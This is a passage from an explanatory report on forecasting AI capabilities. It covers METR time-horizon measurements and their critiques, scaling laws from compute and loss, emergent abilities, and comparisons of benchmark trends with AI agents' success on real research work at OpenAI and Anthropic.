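The flat stretch might seem to explain why horizons grew faster from 2024, since models could have crossed it with little real progress. The study suggests otherwise. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After a simple change of units, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with only 0.4% of the variation unexplained. METR's straight line ignores the flat stretch, so its published horizons behave like ability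 scores labelled in minutes. The growth in ability is then about as METR's chart shows it, but the labels are unreliable for models between 2 and 30 minutes. (Whether equal steps in ability mean anything deeper is the same problem as with the ECI.)

A flat stretch could also appear at lengths that METR has not yet tested. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons will jump with little progress. If they are much harder, horizons could stall while models keep improving. In some fields, the relationship between task length and difficulty for AI fails altogether. Nguyen and Fithian mention that the time humans needed barely predicted which video-understanding tasks AI could do, and Kwa reports that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should reflect the hours they take, did not correlate with models' success.

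### Realistic tasks and typical people

In *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin criticised METR's sample of people and the realism of its tasks. Both criticisms have some support in METR's own data.

Kwa and colleagues checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features of messy real-world work, such as limited resources, unfamiliar situations or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

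However, progress was about as fast on the messier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Witkin's objection is therefore a strong reason not to read a two-hour horizon as the ability to do two hours of ordinary office work, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend. Even the messier half was fairly tidy, though, and the data can't show how fast models are improving at work with ten or more of these features.

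The choice of people to time matters as much as the choice of tasks. When METR gave contractors a few real problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that software. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'. A task that METR counts as eight hours might therefore take someone who knows the project 30 to 90 minutes. METR accepts this and recommends comparing its times with those of a new hire or a freelancer.

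Other choices make people's times too short. METR ignores failed attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that counting such failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR says that using the ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. So measuring people's times more fairly wouldn't necessarily shorten the horizons overall.

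These objections mostly concern the level of the horizons, but errors in the lengths of the long tasks could also affect the slope of the trend. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the long tasks have only estimated times, and that only the newest models' horizons depend on them. If the estimates are twice the true times and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is half the published value, it is 5.5 doublings ahead of the first GPT-4 instead of 6.5, and the average doubling time between them is 18% longer. The effect on growth during 2025 alone would be much larger.

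Kwa also warns that METR's horizons may overstate ability in other kinds of work, a problem that better timing can't solve. Benchmark makers tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two, and AI companies train their models on tasks that a computer can mark. METR's tasks fit both descriptions. Even on benchmarks, horizons differ widely between fields. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer by looking at the screen.

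### Succeeding half the time

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success rate because most employers would not keep an employee who failed at half their assignments. A chart based on that standard can make models look more useful than they are.

Kwa largely agrees about usefulness. People can't hand over every task shorter than eight hours to a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human effort, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to sort out. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for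 those.

Kwa and colleagues defend the trend mainly by pointing out that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. A model's results at one end of the curve can change its estimated horizon at the other, as happened with Opus 4.6's results on short tasks.

Newer results don't settle whether reliability is falling behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, while Opus 4.6's was a tenth of its 50% horizon. Between the two models, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon only 2.2 times. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures come from the original suite and the faulty fit, which generally lowered 80% horizons. In the version that predicted best, all models share the same steepness, so the two horizons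 grow at the same pace by definition.

The 50% horizon is easier to measure than horizons at higher success rates. For Opus 4.6, fitting other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Forecasters who care about when models will be dependable need the higher-rate horizons, and have to accept a wider margin of error.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

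METR responded to the limits of version 1.1 on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that should take people far longer than any in the original suite. METR estimates a capability index, the MCI, in addition to the time horizon.

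The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, so the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. This falls between the doubling times on version 1.1, which were 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The new figure suggests that growth has stayed fast on tasks a computer can mark, but not that it has sped up again. The old difficulties also become more serious as tasks get longer. Estimated times are less certain than measured ones, and the trend could be distorted if difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly with human time over some range of task lengths.

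The update also includes work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. This method is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to show.

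Two tests can't show how fast models are improving at judgment. The first is also hard to interpret without knowing how often METR's researchers would find a colleague's proposal useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread gradually like earlier technologies, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to all of AI research has to assume that judgment will improve along with programming, and there is not yet a trend line for judgment to support that assumption.

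The gap already matters at much shorter task lengths. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about three and a half hours on version 1.1. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than a year later, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours.

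## Forecasting scores from computing power and training results

Epoch AI and METR both plot ability against release dates, but models improve because developers use more computing power, more data and better methods. Developers choose the size of a training run long before anyone can test the finished model, so a forecast based on these inputs can come earlier than one based on the model's scores.

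### From a training run to a score

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss is their average prediction error. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is 1.39 for a probability of 25% and 0.69 for 50%. Loss falls smoothly as training runs grow, while benchmark scores change less regularly, so forecasters often predict the loss first and then convert it into a score.

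Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this on two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They first trained 16 much smaller models, in four sizes and on four amounts of data, for about 1% of the computing power. The forecast had two steps:

1. Predict the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, with the formula L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The small models' results determine A, B, E, α and β. The loss here is the model's error on the benchmark's correct answers, not on ordinary text.
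2. Convert the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, score = b + a/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀))). Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the possible gain, L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint and k is its steepness. About 1,400 snapshots of the small models, saved during training, determine these four numbers.

Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts missed the real scores by 3.8 points on average for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU, both forecasts were within 2 points.

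An error in the first step can grow or shrink in the second. Suppose guessing scores 25%, a perfect model scores 100%, k is 10 and L₀ is 0.8. If the forecast loss is 0.80 and the true loss is 0.75, the forecast score is 9 points too low. If the forecast loss is 0.35 and the true loss is 0.30, where the curve is flat, the forecast score is only 0.3 points too low. The errors of the two steps can also partly cancel. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Bhagia and colleagues misjudged the loss on CommonsenseQA by 18.5% but the score by only 4.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they misjudged the loss by 9.4% and the score by 17.5%.

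Small models also provide little information about the top of the curve because they rarely score well. To keep the fit stable, Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point at which a loss of zero gives a score of 100%. This assumption is reasonable only if the answer key has no errors.

A team at Apple argues that the detour through loss does more harm than good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict the score Q directly from the computing power C:

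−ln Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that random guessing scores zero. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.3, ten times as much computing power raises the score to 71%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 84%. They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error on twelve benchmarks was 2 points, and the largest error, on grade-school mathematics, was 5.6 points.

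Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a one-step forecast, which missed by more than 30 points on average. This conflicts less with Krajewski and colleagues' result than it seems to, because Bhagia and colleagues had to extrapolate much further. The larger of their target models used about 200 times as much computing power as their largest small model. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the ratio of data to parameters constant and left out runs that scored close to guessing. Their direct formula extrapolated better than a two-step fit to the same models, but that doesn't show it would work over a 200-fold increase in computing power.

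Large developers have used such forecasts for their own models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its loss and its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Both predictions were accurate, but *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the HumanEval result for only one of six difficulty groups, the third easiest, and OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. The forecast worked where smaller models already succeeded often enough to show a trend.

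### How often scores follow the loss

The eight benchmarks in the 2024 test were a favorable selection, because its designers had excluded two others with noisier results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores declined, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The criterion was strict, because it counted a sudden S-shaped rise as unpredictable, although the curve in the two-step method might fit some of these cases.

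Even tasks with predictable scores in one study may be unpredictable in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks and some training data. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and then fell in the other, possibly because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices.

Loss is also a poor way to compare models from different developers. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. Competing laboratories use different data, so the method is best suited to a developer planning the next model in a series, and outsiders usually can't apply it to the whole industry.

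### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some tests, small models score close to zero and larger ones suddenly do well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how a dispute about these jumps began. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly past a certain scale. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the scoring. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for an answer that is almost right, and the same models improved smoothly on measures that give partial credit.

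Long tasks show how this can happen. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of getting each step right, raised to the 20th power.

| Success per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An improvement from 50% to 80% per step would be almost invisible on a test with 100 such tasks, but a rise from 90% to 95% triples the score. (Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so their success rates fall less steeply with length.)

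*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a Korean reasoning test. Final scores were near zero for most of the 19 models and rose sharply among the strongest. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the best five models' scores at every intermediate step, but not at the last. That step was a simple division, so errors carried over from earlier steps are a more plausible explanation for the jump than a new ability to divide.

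Forecasters can look for progress too small for an ordinary test to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) lets a model try each problem until it passes, which reveals very small success rates. If, as models grow, the loss falls at the same rate on every token of the answer, the success rate is exp(−c/N^α), where N is model size. This has the same form as Apple's formula, which uses computing power instead of model size.

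Changing the scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using the probability a model assigned to the correct choice. This measure has no all-or-nothing threshold, but scores still began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model gets the point if it gives the correct choice a higher probability than any other choice on offer. The probabilities needn't add up to 100%, because some of the probability goes to words that aren't among the choices. A model that gives the correct choice 20% and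 a wrong one 22% therefore loses the point, while a model that gives the correct choice 15% and no wrong choice more than 10% gets it, despite being less sure of the right answer. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong choices will change on each question.

Some jumps in scores may also be partly luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the starting random numbers. Some series of models improved steadily with size and others jumped. The chance that a model learns a skill may therefore rise gradually with size, even though any single model either learns it or doesn't. The experiments used small models and partly retrained larger ones, because repeating a full-scale training run many times would cost too much.

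A forecaster most needs to know whether anything measurable improves before the score does. On the Korean test, performance on the intermediate steps improved first. On MMLU and C-Eval, only the general loss did, and a forecaster can't know the critical level of loss until some model has passed it.

### Predicting scores from other scores

Jumps can also appear because researchers have tested too few models. If five models span several orders of magnitude in computing power, a steep but smooth curve between two of them looks like a break. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled the gaps with models that other people had already trained. Their method replaces loss with a few ability factors, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index summarizes many scores in one number:

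1. Collect the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks.
2. Find the weighted averages of these scores that best capture the differences between models. Three such factors account for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, for nearly 80%.
3. Fit the target benchmark's scores to the factors: log-odds of the score = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + constant.

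Within a family of models, each factor S rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computing power, so it is a poor predictor on its own when a forecaster pools models from many developers.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks from the original list of "emergent" abilities, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, the scores followed smooth curves. The factors predicted the stronger models' scores far more accurately than training computing power did. The researchers published their equations in May 2024, and by September these had given reasonable predictions for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

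Their forecasts for agents, models that use tools over many steps, were also close, but the test was small. They held out only the best models, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. All of this work predates the first reasoning models.

The method predicts one of a model's scores from its other scores, so researchers must run a new model on the standard benchmarks before they can use the equation. To forecast a score for a model that doesn't exist yet, they must first predict the factors themselves.

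### Does pretraining still predict scores?

More recently, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested forecasts of how well a model *can* do after pretraining with a given amount of computing power. They used thousands of open-weight models that developers had trained further after pretraining. For each benchmark, they drew an S-shaped boundary with 98% of the models' scores below it. They fitted the boundary to scores from one period and checked it on scores from the next, using four periods up to March 2025.

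On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A 2-point drop, to 96%, would still mean that twice as many models as expected had exceeded the boundary. Across all six benchmarks, the curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignored computing power. The test covered only amounts of computing power that appeared in both periods, so it doesn't show how well the curve predicts the scores of larger training runs.

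Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on hard MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, which extends to 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%, even though that benchmark had looked stable from one period to the next. Some of these gains probably came from training on more data, which also takes more computing power. But a forecaster who assumed that scores depend only on a model's size would have greatly underestimated the later scores on both tests.

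Reinforcement learning, which drove much of the recent progress in mathematics, comes after pretraining and has its own curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after reinforcement learning with computing power C, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the success rate is halfway between R₀ and A, and B is the steepness. The curve predicts success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Predicting a benchmark score would take another conversion.

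These forecasts don't yet extend far beyond the data they are fitted to. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that they are very reliable in mathematics up to twice the computing power used for the fit, but less so in programming and planning. Scores often level off only late in training, so early data are of little use for predicting the maximum score.

It may be possible to test a model's potential before reinforcement learning. For ten models, *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared tests given straight after pretraining with later scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark of command-line tasks. The most predictive test started a model partway through a task and checked whether any of 32 attempts succeeded. Its rank correlation with the later scores was 0.93. This is a promising way to tell which model will do best, but a ranking doesn't predict the scores themselves.

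Forecasts can also account for the computing power a model uses while answering. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts at programming problems and predicted held-out success rates with an average error of 2.8 points. But the formula doesn't cover thinking for longer within one attempt, which is how reasoning models mostly use the extra computing power.

Every new benchmark also needs a new conversion from loss to score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual curve assumes one average loss can predict every score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the fit can depend on the starting values of the search. If small models score zero on a new test, their scores can't be used to fit a curve. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) offers a partial remedy for programming tests by estimating separate abilities for models and scaffolds. These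 estimates can predict results on a benchmark left out of the fit, or for a new pairing of a known model with a known scaffold.

### Computing power or release date

Outsiders often can't use computing power to forecast the leading models' scores because developers no longer publish it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 selected models. Training computing power was missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026. Only seven of the 62 had both a computing power figure and a METR time horizon, far too few to establish how time horizon depends on computing power.

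A release date is always public, and it reflects both growth in computing power and improvements in methods. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts based on release date with forecasts based on computing power, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and predicted the scores of later ones that set records. Some methods predicted the score directly. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either a single ability factor like the one in observational scaling laws or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

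| Intermediate measure | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Ability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores better than computing power when the forecast used either intermediate measure, but slightly worse when it used neither. There were few record-setting models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a separate comparison that included weaker models, forecasts from computing power had an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for forecasts from release date. This makes sense because developers often release small and large models on the same day. Computing power is therefore better for forecasting the scores of models of different sizes, but release date seems at least as good for forecasting the best score at a given time.

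Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks from release dates and Elo ratings. The results are now known and can be compared with both these forecasts and the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey of about the same time.

| Benchmark | Formula's forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
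| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula and the survey made similar errors on the first two benchmarks, but the survey was much closer on RE-Bench. The formula was at a disadvantage there because its RE-Bench data came from tests run with little effort to get the best performance from the models. Such effort can raise scores considerably. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best public scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% to 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that the forecasts might be too low because they ignored the new reasoning models.

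They forecast that a model would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. This was nearly exact, since Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, but the benchmark's faulty tasks and contamination make that success less impressive. They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, but the December date was about a year too late.

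Extending a trend by date assumes that its causes keep growing at the same pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) drops this assumption and makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in computing power:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past computing growth) × future computing growth

If computing power and the time horizon have both doubled twice a year, and computing power then doubles only once a year, the horizon will also double once a year. A milestone four doublings away would take four years instead of two. The forecast uses past data from OpenAI alone and the company's spending plans up to 2030. It also implies that the horizon would stop growing if computing power did. That is a strong assumption, since better methods can raise scores without larger training runs. It is hard to test with past data, because computing power and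 time horizons have mostly grown together.

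## Comparing benchmark trends with real work

Forecasts based on computing power, release dates or earlier scores all predict another benchmark score. Someone who wants to know when AI will take over a kind of work, such as AI research, still has to infer that from the score, and the inference has become hard to trust. METR's older task suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and software maintainers would have accepted only about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Some forecasters have therefore turned to records of what AI does in real work.

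They also hope to learn sooner whether progress is speeding up. In a July note, METR (2026) calls faster growth in capability scores a lagging measure, because it appears only after faster research has produced better models. Data on how much AI helps researchers could show the change earlier. But most of these data come from AI companies, and each kind measures something different.

### Research tasks that agents finish alone

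In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for its agents on research tasks inside the company from January to July, grouped by how long a person would need for each task. A November update revised the method and extended the series. In the revised figures, agents completed without help an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October.

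That is a gain of 1.05 log-odds in seven months, or 1.8 a year. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose at the same rate, and the median rate for recent benchmarks was 2.1 a year. On tasks of this length, OpenAI's agents improved at real work nearly as fast as models improved on benchmarks.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. If a company had only these two kinds of task, in equal numbers, its success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63% even if the agents did not improve. The rate can also understate progress, because researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks of the same length. Most task lengths are probably estimates, because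 companies rarely have a person repeat and time a task that an agent has already done.

OpenAI also judges its own progress. Gear Live (2026) points out that the company set itself the goal of an "automated research intern", defined it, and took the measurements that showed it had met the goal. Some of its September evidence measured the amount of work rather than its success. In mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents spent more than $600 a day on them, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000. By the November update, the median was $2,400 at list prices. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the agents produced more than three days of research output for every day of human work. These figures show how heavily OpenAI relies on its agents, but wasted effort can raise them as easily as good results.

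Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length when it released its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth.

### A gap of 33 to 41 times

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues from these two charts that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. The comparison has three steps:

1. Find the task length at which a company's agents succeed 80% of the time. Naam puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after some adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google.
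2. Convert the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into an 80% time horizon, using the rule of thumb that five points double the horizon.
3. Divide the converted horizon by the length from inside the company.

The converted horizons must be about 9 hours at OpenAI and 6 hours at Google, since they are 33 and 41 times as long as the observed lengths. Naam finds a gap of more than 100 times for the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario from 2025.

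Much of the gap could come from different definitions of task length. METR measures task length by the time a newcomer to the project would need. If OpenAI and Google instead use the time their own experienced researchers would need, the same task counts as much shorter. In METR's small experiment, the two times differed by a factor of 5 to 18. The table applies both ends of that range to Naam's gaps.

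| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Length implied by the ECI | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |
| Gap | 33 times | 41 times |
| Gap if experienced staff are 5 times as fast | 6.6 times | 8.2 times |
| Gap if experienced staff are 18 times as fast | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

Naam knows of this problem, but puts the difference at no more than tenfold and concludes that it can't explain the whole gap. That is probably right, since a factor of ten would leave 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold gaps, and even a factor of 18 wouldn't close them. But METR's experiment covered only a few problems, so nobody can say with much confidence how large the remaining gap is.

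Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which probably explains some of the remaining gap. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks.

### How much the adjustments matter

Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers who give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and for errors in the tools that agents use. At a threshold of 80%, even a small number of unsolvable tasks makes a large difference. METR's curve with a steepness of 0.6, the value for Claude Opus 4.6, fits OpenAI's data fairly well. Starting from 80% success at 16 minutes, the curve predicts 49% for tasks of nearly three hours, close to the reported 46%.

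On that curve, if 5% of the tasks are hopeless, the correction raises an unadjusted length of 10 minutes to 16 minutes. If 10% are hopeless, the unadjusted length is only 5 minutes. If 20% are hopeless, agents can't reliably exceed 80% success at any task length, however good they are. The 16-minute estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

Naam describes only OpenAI's figure as adjusted. If 5% of Google's tasks were hopeless too, its 9 minutes would become about 15, and the 41-fold gap would shrink to about 25-fold. If 10% were hopeless, Google's figure would be about 29 minutes and the gap about 13-fold. These estimates don't account for the different definitions of task length.

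The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because nobody measured the 9 and 6 hours directly. An ECI score 3 points too high makes the converted horizon about 1.5 times too long. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) made a similar conversion from Anthropic's version of the index and predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR then measured about 3 hours for an early version of the model, and the prediction for the launch version fell to 4.6 hours. The early version may have been weaker than the launch version, so part of the difference may not have been prediction error.

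### Is the gap growing?

If AI is worse at real work than on benchmarks but improves at the same rate on both, the gap moves a forecast back by a fixed time. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If AI also improves more slowly at real work, the delay keeps growing. For example, going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour week requires 7.2 doublings. Counting from October 2026, agents would reach week-long tasks in December 2028 if task length doubles every 3.6 months, but not until early 2031 if it doubles half as fast.

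Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours don't fit that claim well. Success on those tasks rose from 23% to 46%. If the curve keeps its steepness of 0.6, the task length at any given success rate doubled every 2.8 months. If the steepness is 1, it doubled every 4.6 months. Both are close to METR's pace.

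The two results could both be right if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, or if most of the improvement came before June. Noise could also explain the difference. At METR's pace, success on 16-minute tasks should have risen from about 72% to 80% between June and October, and a modest change in the mix of tasks could hide such a rise or create the appearance of one. The company data support a large gap, of uncertain size, between AI's performance on tests and at real work, but they don't yet show that AI improves more slowly at real work.

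### A faster index at Anthropic

Agents that need help with most long tasks can still speed up the people they work for. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied this effect at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

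The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The next table shows how much this range affects the forecast for a milestone that was four years away at the old pace.

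| Estimate | Speed-up | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 3.6 years |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 2.9 years |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | 1.7 | 2.4 years |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 1.4 years |

Anthropic had reported the 1.7 figure when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Public scores leave out such models. On Epoch AI's public index, the record in mid-August was still slightly below the old trend line. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI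 in 2027* that public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that this view is hard to maintain when the unreleased models are included.

A slope that covers only one year depends heavily on its last few points, so the unreleased models need careful checking, which the public can't do. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, mentions other weaknesses in the index: most benchmarks were already too easy for that model, the choice of benchmarks affected its score, and few tests and models linked Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, which makes the link unreliable.

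METR offers two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4 that it gets when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the pooled figure less reliable. METR also says that it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favors tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

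Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but forecasters then have to rely largely on METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

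The outside review was still useful because Anthropic's public account had been more reassuring. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

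### AI or more spending?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls this guess very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. The guess doesn't apply to the whole preceding year, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Earlier in 2026, other observers had given AI less credit. Anthropic attributed the upward bend in its index at the time of Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Even if both views were right in spring, they could have been out of date by autumn.

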